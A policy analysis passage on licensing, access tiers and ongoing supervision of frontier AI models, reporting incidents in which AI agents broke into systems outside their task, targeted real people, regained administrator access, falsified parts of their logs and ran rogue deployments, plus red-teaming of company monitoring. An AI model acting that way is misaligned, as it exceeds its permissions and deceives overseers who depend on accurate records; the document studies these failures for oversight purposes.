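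The developer then has to submit a model that testers can run, because a written report would cover only the tests the developer chose. Warner's bill requires the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model. For a service like Fable 5, testers would also need the filters. They would have to run the model with the filters on to learn what an ordinary customer can get, and with them off to learn what an attacker gets if the filters fail.

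Handing over weights creates another copy that could be stolen. Other governments might also object to the NSA getting every new American model three weeks early, since it breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work. Testers could reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's own machines, and giving the job to a civilian agency would help with those objections.

### Who tests, and who pays them

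According to Stan, the Senate fight was over who runs the safety tests. The executive order relies on the NSA, while Hawley and Blumenthal rely on the Energy Department and Jayapal relies on isolated government facilities. Isolation is sensible because AI agents have taken unsanctioned action against real systems during tests.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a private assessor, called an independent verification organisation. The assessor would get unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would judge the developer's safety system as a whole and would not have to approve each release.

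Critics of licensing worry that large companies will capture the process. These companies know more than the regulator, employ most of the experts, and can afford compliance work that would put a small rival out of business. The proposals give some grounds for this worry. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor depends on the company it judges for income. In Warner's bill, the board that decides which capabilities are dangerous may include members from AI developers. Anthropic has also offered lawmakers a draft bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

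The bills include some safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a gentler version first. The assessor can lose its licence if models it passed turn out to lack adequate protection. Members of Warner's board would have to stay out of votes that directly benefit their employer. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, asking that government set the standards and that audits be mandatory and independent.

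If only companies that have spent $10 billion must hire an assessor, the rule cannot protect them from smaller rivals, which are exempt. If a small company's model does reach a dangerous capability, the government could pay for the tests. Warner's bill already provides for subsidised access to a government test facility. A large company could still shape the standard itself, and the best defence against that is to publish the standard and let outsiders criticise it. A classified test, like the one in the executive order, makes such criticism much harder.

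### What the tests have to prove

The choice between requiring a licence and giving the government a power to block release probably matters more than the exact wording of the safety standard. A licensing rule normally requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, while a power to block requires the government to show that it is not. When the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be, the model stays off the market under a licensing rule but goes on sale under a power to block.

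The licensing standard is also hard to word. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors judge whether protection is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. An assessor would therefore have to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and no existing test of an AI model is nearly that precise. The Senate negotiators preferred "reasonable" precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

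The science of evaluation is generally weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the necessary evaluation methods, measures for loss of control and certified assessors don't yet exist and will take years to build. It also warns that Congress could cancel state laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready.

This is a serious objection to a standard like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a weaker objection to testing itself. Without a licence, the developer still decides whether to release the model, relying on the same poor tests and with a commercial reason to interpret them favourably. Poor tests also reveal problems, such as the unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute counted. A regulator could ask for narrower proof that testers can check, for example that a skilled team with two weeks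 of access failed to get working attack code past the filters. Passing would show only that this team failed in that time. Although Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model, reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards appeared within days of its release.

A licence should carry conditions. It could limit the first weeks to certain customers, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.6, or require a particular filter to stay on. It also has to name the exact version it covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a licence for the weights alone would let the developer sell the unfiltered product without further approval. The FRONTIER Act treats some changes, such as a major new feature or the release of the weights, as "substantial modifications" that require a new report. A licensing law could use the same list to decide when the regulator tests again.

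### How much time a review takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on a capabilities index, where the median lead has lasted about 49 days. A 30-day review takes up about 61% of that time. The 45 days in the AI Safety Board bill take up about 92%, and the 21 days in the Secure AI Development Act about 43%. The 90 days in the May draft of the executive order would have been nearly twice as long as the median lead.

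Given these figures, a developer would hate to be the only one waiting. If it had to hold a finished model for 45 days while its rivals released theirs on schedule, it could expect to lead for about four days. In the half of cases where the lead is shorter than the median, it might never lead at all.

A model may keep most of its value despite a review, because customers go on using it after it loses the lead. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep Fable 5 available for at least a year after its release, although a successor is already out. A 30-day review equals 8% of that year, and a 45-day review equals 12%. The delay may be shorter than the review, since a developer can prepare its launch while the government tests the model. If every leading developer waits equally long, all the release dates move back together and the leads last as long as before. But developers outside the law's reach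 would gain, which is a drawback of any rule that one country adopts alone.

A better model may help a doctor or a programmer, and a delay means they would get each new model a month later. The delay is still worthwhile, at least for models with strong cyber abilities, because defenders can use the month to prepare. Warner's bill would let operators of power grids, banks and similar systems try a new model against their own software before criminals can. The June order gives trusted partners early access for the same purpose.

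The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, slightly less than the review in Warner's bill. A delay before release would have lasted about as long without taking a tool away from people who already depended on it. But a delay helps only if the review finds the problem, and in this case the government's early look did not prevent the suspension.

The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an understaffed office can keep a model off the market without deciding anything. Counting it as approval gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly. A fair rule would treat a missed deadline as approval, but pause the deadline while the developer owes the regulator information and allow the regulator one extension if it gives written reasons. Warner's bill needs no such rule because the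 NSA can't refuse a model. The bill does fine a developer that skips the 21-day period at least $100,000 a day, after giving it a week to withdraw the model and hand it over.

### Appeals and free speech

Developers need a way to appeal licensing decisions that go against them. The Senate negotiators planned to let developers challenge these decisions in federal court. The FRONTIER Act does not create a licence, but it would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model in an emergency. The developer would then get a quick hearing, followed by review in the federal courts in Washington. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

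Appeals matter even more in the United States because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. A developer could argue that weights are published information, that a model's answers are text people have a right to read, and that a licence is therefore censorship in advance. This argument seems strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights. It is weaker for a hosted service that takes actions for its customers, because few people would consider an action such as breaking into a hospital's computers to be speech.

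A licensing law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covers what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses. It would also help to copy the safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which put the burden of proof on the censor and required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. Those safeguards fit a power to block release better than a true licence, which requires the developer to prove its case. How the courts would treat an AI model is uncertain, and that alone might lead a cautious legislature to choose mandatory testing with a power to block.

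### When one country's licence decides for everyone

Under Warner's bill, customers abroad, such as the Swedish insurer, would also have to wait for a model until the American process was complete. The bill applies before a developer offers a model in "interstate or foreign commerce", so an American company could not avoid the wait by launching in Sweden first. Under the June order, American officials also help choose who gets a covered model early, and they do not have to include foreign customers such as a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Stockholm.

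The tests for an American licence would also reflect American concerns. Testers might check whether a model can attack the US power grid but never test the model in Hindi or Swahili. If another country using the model treated the licence as proof of safety, it would be relying on tests that weren't designed for its own risks.

The case for home-country licensing is that without it, a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI decides alone when to release a model worldwide. A public body that has to give reasons for its decisions is an improvement, even for people abroad who can't vote for it. Users everywhere also share the same weights, so a test in Virginia that finds a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects people in Brazil too.

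This defence works better for approvals than for refusals. A user country can add its own tests and keep out a model that Washington has approved, as the EU can under its AI Act, or it can recognise the American licence. But it cannot approve a hosted model that Washington has refused. The home country could reduce this problem by telling other governments about a refusal and its reasons, and by hearing their objections before the decision becomes final. None of the designs in the table is known to give other governments a right to this.

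## Setting who may use which capabilities

A model that has passed its tests can go to different users on different terms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latest successors of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such products differ in their *access conditions*, the rules on who may use which capabilities of a model, from where and for what purpose.

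### Five ways to restrict access

A limit on a capability, such as the kind Fable 5's classifiers enforce, applies to every user, so the developer doesn't have to know who anyone is. But it reduces privacy, because machines, and sometimes people, read what users write. The classifiers also filter requests by subject rather than motive, so a programmer checking her own code for security holes looks much like an attacker.

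Anthropic's early filters blocked a lot of legitimate work. SecurityWeek reports that the company expected about 85% fewer filter interventions on a later model, Opus 5, than on Fable 5. Opus 5 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, but its filters still block requests to write attack code. Loosening a filter helps both honest users and attackers, though some attackers get past even the strict version.

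A developer can also limit what comes out of the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to submit their code to Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to list flaws and suggest repairs. Customers can't prompt Mythos themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access because an attacker can't steer the model. That seems right, but a list of flaws is also useful to someone who has obtained another company's code. Anthropic limits scans to code the customer owns, and enforcing that limit requires knowing something about the customer.

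Limits by *type of user* require checking who the user is. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals applying to its programme for security professionals for a passport, driving licence or similar photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares such checks to the "know your customer" rules for banks. The comparison is good, except that governments write the rules for banks, while AI companies have written these themselves.

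An identity check confirms who applied, but it reveals little about their intentions and can't show whether someone else later takes over the account. Developers therefore add rules against stolen logins. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key. Identity checks also exclude some honest people, such as researchers who work under a pseudonym, and they leave the developer holding a list of people who look for security holes, which would be a target for theft.

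To limit use by *purpose*, a developer must know what the work is for and whether the user has the right to do it. Anthropic approves members for work on their own systems and makes them apply again before they serve customers. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or build it into products for others. Both companies rely mostly on what applicants tell them and on later monitoring. Anthropic's list of forbidden activity includes "any request with stated malicious intent", but most criminals will hide their intent.

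Of the five limits, this one probably reduces privacy the most, because the developer has to keep users' requests to check later what they did. Those requests may describe unrepaired security holes in a hospital's network. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption.

A limit by *place* requires someone to decide whether the location that counts is the user's, the employer's or the server's. For an employee of the Swedish insurer on a trip to Texas, these could be three different countries. Developers can estimate the user's location from an internet address or a payment card, which reveals little that they don't already have. Users can get around the estimate with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

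Limits that vary by region produce *regional variants* of a model. A provider can make one cheaply by changing the filters, instructions or tools for accounts in one region, as OpenAI does by offering its agents' payment function only in the United States. It can also train separate weights, which is more expensive. Either way, the regional variant is a separate version and needs its own tests.

*Nationality* is the hardest condition to check. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, so the developer would need passports, and the deployer would have to collect them from every employee of every customer. The US order of June 2026 set this condition, and Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone in response. An opinion column in Business Standard called the order "completely unimplementable", partly because many of the people working on the models at Anthropic were not US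 citizens.

The government soon gave up on checking individuals. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. This made employers responsible for knowing their own staff. Approving organisations also addresses the danger better than checking nationality, which would let in an American criminal and keep out an engineer at a Kenyan hospital.

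### The tiers in use

Project Glasswing was the first large scheme of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, the company gave access for defensive use to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

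By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also acknowledges that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had them or would get them once they met the security requirements, which is at most about one in a thousand if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

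Anthropic replaced this arrangement on 6 October with three tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above the standard access that everyone gets.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check, and login security for organisations |
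| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and writing attack code | Up to 75 users, background checks, proof of past work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work | Approval, and for individuals an identity check and a security key |
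| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and research on flaws | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Members of Glasswing move to Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team answers. It sets no target for Specialized Access. None of the tiers lifts the biology filters, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. The Swedish software firm from the earlier example couldn't use any of these tiers in its assistant, because the insurer's employees type their own questions and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

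In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model that it classes as having critical cyber capability. Daybreak customers got access before the wider public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ordinary users now get Astra with standard safeguards, which block advanced cyber requests. Organisations with Red approval get fewer refusals and can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work.

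These terms can change quickly. On 21 November, OpenAI's published rules reserved the less restricted Astra for Red customers. Nine days later, OpenAI also allowed it for Blue users inside an organisation with Red approval. The change is reasonable, but OpenAI did not need any public body's agreement to make it. A regulator that had licensed a particular version would want to be told before such a change.

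Neither company's programme page gives the number of members admitted, so outsiders can't tell how selective the tiers are. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models is also now a competitive advantage for security firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing, and rivals that Anthropic left out had to compete without Mythos.

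A regulator could fix much of this without choosing the members itself. It could require developers to publish their criteria and how many applicants they accept and refuse in each country, give a written reason for each refusal, and allow appeals to someone outside the company. At present, an applicant whom Anthropic refuses may reapply after seven days.

### Screening 300 million people

A developer might prefer to screen all its users and restrict only the suspicious ones. Suppose a service has 300 million users, of whom 3,000 have harmful aims, and a check catches 99% of those 3,000 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A real check could easily be less accurate.

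The check catches 2,970 of the harmful users and misses 30. It also flags 1% of the other 299,997,000 users, which is 2,999,970 people. About one in a thousand flagged users has harmful aims, compared with one in 100,000 of all users, so the check narrows the search a great deal. But a developer that closed every flagged account would shut out about a thousand innocent people for each harmful one.

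The obvious remedy is to check the flagged people again. Assuming the second check has the same error rates as the first, the table shows how much the results depend on whether both checks make the same mistakes.

| Stage | People flagged | Harmful users among them | Share | Harmful users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 3,002,940 | 2,970 | 1 in 1,011 | 30 |
| After a second check that errs independently | about 32,940 | about 2,940 | 1 in 11 | about 60 |
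| After a second check that repeats half of the false alarms | about 1,503,000 | about 2,940 | 1 in 511 | about 60 |

An independent second check would be a big improvement, though ten out of eleven flagged people would still be innocent and the system would miss twice as many harmful users. A second classifier that reads the same messages is unlikely to be independent, because if the first flags a novelist's questions about poison, the second probably will too.

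A human reviewer or an identity check would provide new information, but reviewing three million people at ten minutes a case would take about 500,000 hours, a year's work for some 310 people. Asking for passports instead would mean collecting three million of them, nearly all from people who have done nothing wrong.

Tiers help because they shrink the group that needs checking. Suppose only 100,000 people apply for the dangerous capability, including, in the worst case, all 3,000 harmful users. The same check now flags 2,970 harmful applicants and 970 harmless ones, so about three out of four flags are correct. The other 299.9 million users don't have to show a passport. But the 30 harmful applicants who pass get the model with fewer safeguards, so the tiers also need monitoring after approval.

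The response to a flag matters as much as the error rate. Fable 5 sent flagged requests to an older model, so innocent users lost little. That is reasonable when 999 in 1,000 flags are wrong, but it would be unreasonable to close those users' accounts or call the police.

### Governments ask for access

Europe's attempt to get access to Mythos shows how these conditions affect whole countries. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model before its April announcement. On 1 June, Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have access. European Commission officials had just travelled to San Francisco to negotiate access, and Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

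The two sides still had to agree on how much Anthropic would see of European systems while ENISA used the model. Any government that uses a model hosted by a foreign company faces this problem. If the model finds security flaws in European networks, the American company hosting it will have a record of them, which American authorities may be able to demand.

Anthropic could not decide this alone either, because it needed special permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model abroad, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. The June order complicated the talks further. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter said that the British institute had not received 5.1 either. Access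 to OpenAI's model was easier to get, and ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The same issue reached the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in June. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes a debate that had moved on from safety pledges to who may use the strongest models, on what terms, and whether governments can switch them off. The G7 can't order a company to open or close a model. Each member government would have to carry out any agreement under its own law, and the United States would decide on most of the models.

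### China restricts copies and leaves the service open

In July, sources told Reuters that China was considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced AI models and had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about it, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Business Standard reported that the talks concerned models the companies had not yet released and that officials had made no decision.

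The draft that followed on 16 October was narrower than this suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including the weights and source code of the most capable models. Putting such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. But foreigners could still use it through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.

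Accounts differ on which models China's proposed export controls would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a model trained on "important data" that also has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or ranks in the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) treats the data and technical thresholds as separate grounds, so a very large model would qualify even if it wasn't trained on important data. It also adds a computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

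The draft promises easier treatment, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

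For an Indian company, the American and Chinese approaches have nearly opposite effects. The American order in June cut off a hosted service. China's draft would leave the hosted service running but make it harder to get a copy of the weights, the only form of access Beijing couldn't later withdraw. A company that used the hosted service instead would depend more on China, even though it could use the same models as before.

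### Security against defence

The security argument for restricting access, much like the one for delaying release, is that selected defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access" and recommends that policymakers treat such models as an urgent national security risk. Each extra user also adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse. China's Commerce Ministry gives a similar reason for its own controls, citing attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups.

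User countries reply that attackers won't wait for them. These countries get some of the benefit without access, because a fix to Windows or a web browser protects a hospital in Nairobi as soon as the hospital installs it. But Microsoft won't check the software that a Swedish pension agency wrote for itself. Someone in Sweden has to, and without a comparable tool they will work more slowly than an attacker who has one.

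Anthropic's forecast supports the user countries' case. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access 100 days later, when between 27% and 55% of that period had passed. A restriction that makes sense in the first weeks can leave defenders abroad worse off than attackers by the end of the period. Such restrictions should therefore expire on a set date unless the government can show that attackers still lack comparable tools.

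It is harder to know whether governments really restrict models for security. The Business Standard column notes that many past trade restrictions justified on security grounds were protectionist. It also takes China's change of course as a sign that the security fear may be genuine, since cheap models had been extending Chinese economic power. The motives are probably mixed. Output-only products like Claude Security offer a partial test, because a government concerned about misuse should be willing to let foreign hospitals receive repairs from a model they can't prompt.

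None of these arrangements gives user countries the final decision:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Position of user countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company tiers | Anthropic or OpenAI | Their organisations apply like any other customer |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government | Their organisations may apply, but a foreign government takes part in the review |
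| US letter of 26 June | The Commerce Secretary, who could change the list "at any time" | They depended on getting their organisations onto the list |
| ENISA's access to Mythos | Anthropic, with US permission | The EU could negotiate but not insist |
| China's draft controls | Chinese authorities, through export licences | They keep the hosted service but may not get the weights |
| A G7 agreement | Each member government, under its own law | Countries outside the G7 would have no vote |

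An essay in UN Today objects that Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos with no government mandate or international oversight. It calls a treaty unrealistic and suggests that the major powers first agree on risk thresholds and testing standards. A smaller step would be to let each country's cybersecurity agency vouch for the country's hospitals, banks and power companies. The agency already knows them, so they would have to send fewer documents to an American company. The developer could still refuse access, but it would have to explain the refusal to a government.

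## Supervising the service while it runs

A developer can change a hosted model's weights, instructions, safeguards or tools worldwide in a single day. People may therefore be using a different system in July from the one regulators approved in June.

An approval can also go out of date even if the approved setting doesn't change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give the agents in its cyber tests open internet access, because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, and in July 2026 some of its test agents used the access to target real people.

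Some models never come up for approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Keeping track of changes

A supervisor could start by requiring a *version register*, a list of every version of the model that the developer runs. Each entry would give the version's dates, countries, cloud routes and test results. The register need not contain the model's weights, because a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, is enough to show whether two versions use the same weights. If the Swedish insurer's assistant started rejecting valid claims, an investigator could look up what had changed just before.

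Deployers write thousands of their own instructions, so the register would cover only the developer's defaults and the limits the developer sets for deployers. It should also include internal models that can use tools, because a register without them would have had no entry for OpenAI's prototype.

The FRONTIER Act separates "substantial modifications" from all other changes. Three classes would work better, because many changes should be tested but don't need a full review.

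| Class | Examples | Tests | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A corrected typing error in the instructions, a faster server | Automatic checks | To everyone at once, with an entry in the register |
| Notifiable | Shorter instructions, a looser filter, a new substitute model, more computing per answer | Earlier tests of anything the change could affect, repeated in several languages and on each cloud route | In stages, after notice to the regulator |
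| Reviewable | New weights, a tool that lets agents spend money or contact other agents | A new review by outside testers | In stages, after approval |

The table includes computing per answer because increasing it can make a model more capable without changing its weights, as with OpenAI's o1. The procedure also needs an exception for emergencies. A developer that discovers an attack should be able to tighten a filter immediately and send in the tests later, but it shouldn't be able to loosen a filter before sending in the tests.

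A developer that shortens the standing instructions for its coding agents to save money may change their behaviour in more than minor ways. After the July attack, OpenAI compared agents using its commercial instructions and software with agents using the lighter instructions from its research tests. In preliminary experiments, the commercial set-up could cut the tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of the rate seen with the research set-up. The software also differed, so the instructions may explain only part of the reduction.

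If the shorter instructions raised the rate of such behaviour from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a service that handles a million agent tasks a day would go from about 100 cases a day to 10,000. At the higher rate, a test of only 300 runs would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one case. The developer should therefore run the tests before making the change, and a full review is necessary only if the results are bad.

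Suppose the developer lets agents that work for different customers leave notes for each other, so that they don't repeat work. This change needs a new review, even though the weights and filters stay the same and engineers might see it as a convenience. If testers have only run the agents one at a time, they have no evidence of how a group behaves. In the new review, testers should run many agents together, look at what the agents pass on (including customers' private data) and check that staff can stop them all.

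Some faults are too rare for any test to catch, so the developer should release changes in stages. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, like ChatGPT, a first stage of 0.1% is 1.2 million people. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would reach about 12 of them, compared with 12,000 people in a full release. A first stage of 10,000 people would be too small, because it would have only about a one in ten chance of including anyone affected. The first group should also cover several countries and languages.

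The developer must keep the earlier version ready to run in case something goes wrong. Switching back doesn't undo what agents have already done, though. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared system, and used it to regain administrator access. Staff therefore also have to look for whatever the withdrawn version left behind.

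### What a supervisor can inspect

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify safety claims without deeper access. Test results are the easiest thing for a company to hand over, but a supervisor should also ask for a list of every test the company started, including those it abandoned.

Aggregate usage data, such as the number of blocked requests per version, country and language, reveals little about individuals. A sudden fall in blocked requests after an update could mean that the filter has broken. But a supervisor who sees only totals can miss a problem. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents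 sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply.

Logs contain much more, including what an agent did and often its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. But they are hard to use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the July attack. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". This used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. A supervisor would need its own computing budget and a second set of records that agents can't edit.

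Staff can explain things the logs leave out, such as why somebody ignored an alert, but only if they feel free to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, frightened staff would tell a supervisor less. A legal right to talk to the regulator would help.

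Supervisors can also test the safeguards by attacking them. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents. METR and Redwood employees did the same at OpenAI and published the results in October. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies, which supervisors could not have found by reading the companies' written safety policies.

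### Audits and evaluators inside the company

Illinois will have outside audits from 2028. An auditor who comes at set intervals can ask every developer the same questions and compare the answers from year to year. METR has already tried something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not make them very robust. METR expected the risk to grow within months. The July attack confirmed the general warning, though OpenAI could not have learned which test to stop from a report covering February and March.

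Audits are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Fable 5 went on sale in June and had two successors by early December, so a yearly audit could miss an entire version.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for weeks or months, with access like an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators that keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.

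Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it doesn't appear to meet the letter's condition on other business. METR is a better fit because it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

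OpenAI followed on 16 November with a safety agreement with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get internal material such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR is examining monitoring and *alignment* (whether a model does what its developer intends). It is focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)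 describes the access as "scoped", but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right, because an employee can come across a problem nobody asked about, while an evaluator with six weeks and one subject probably won't.

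The companies have also argued with evaluators about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

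Dependence on the company's goodwill can influence a report even when the company has no veto over it. METR acknowledges that, while editing its report on the July attack, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. That worry affected some of its judgement calls, though METR stands by its conclusions.

A law could remove much of that pressure by making access compulsory. Anthropic's draft bill would partly do this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions. Audits and embedded evaluators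 work best together, with the audit checking, among other things, how the company responded to the evaluators' warnings.

### Passing logs between countries

A user country's supervisor may need logs that are stored abroad. The text of the Swedish insurer's question and answer, for example, is stored in Virginia for no more than 30 days. The formal way to get evidence from another country is often a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Such a request usually requires a criminal case and can take months, so the text would probably be gone before an answer came.

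Privacy law restricts transfers in the other direction. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data may leave the EU only on certain grounds, for example if the European Commission has found that the receiving country protects it adequately. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or agency isn't enough by itself. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The American CLOUD Act allows agreements that give other governments direct access to data held by US companies, but these cover serious crime, not routine supervision.

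Secrecy is a separate problem, because a log with no personal data can still reveal how a company trains its models. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it. Banking and medical secrecy rules may also apply, depending on what users typed.

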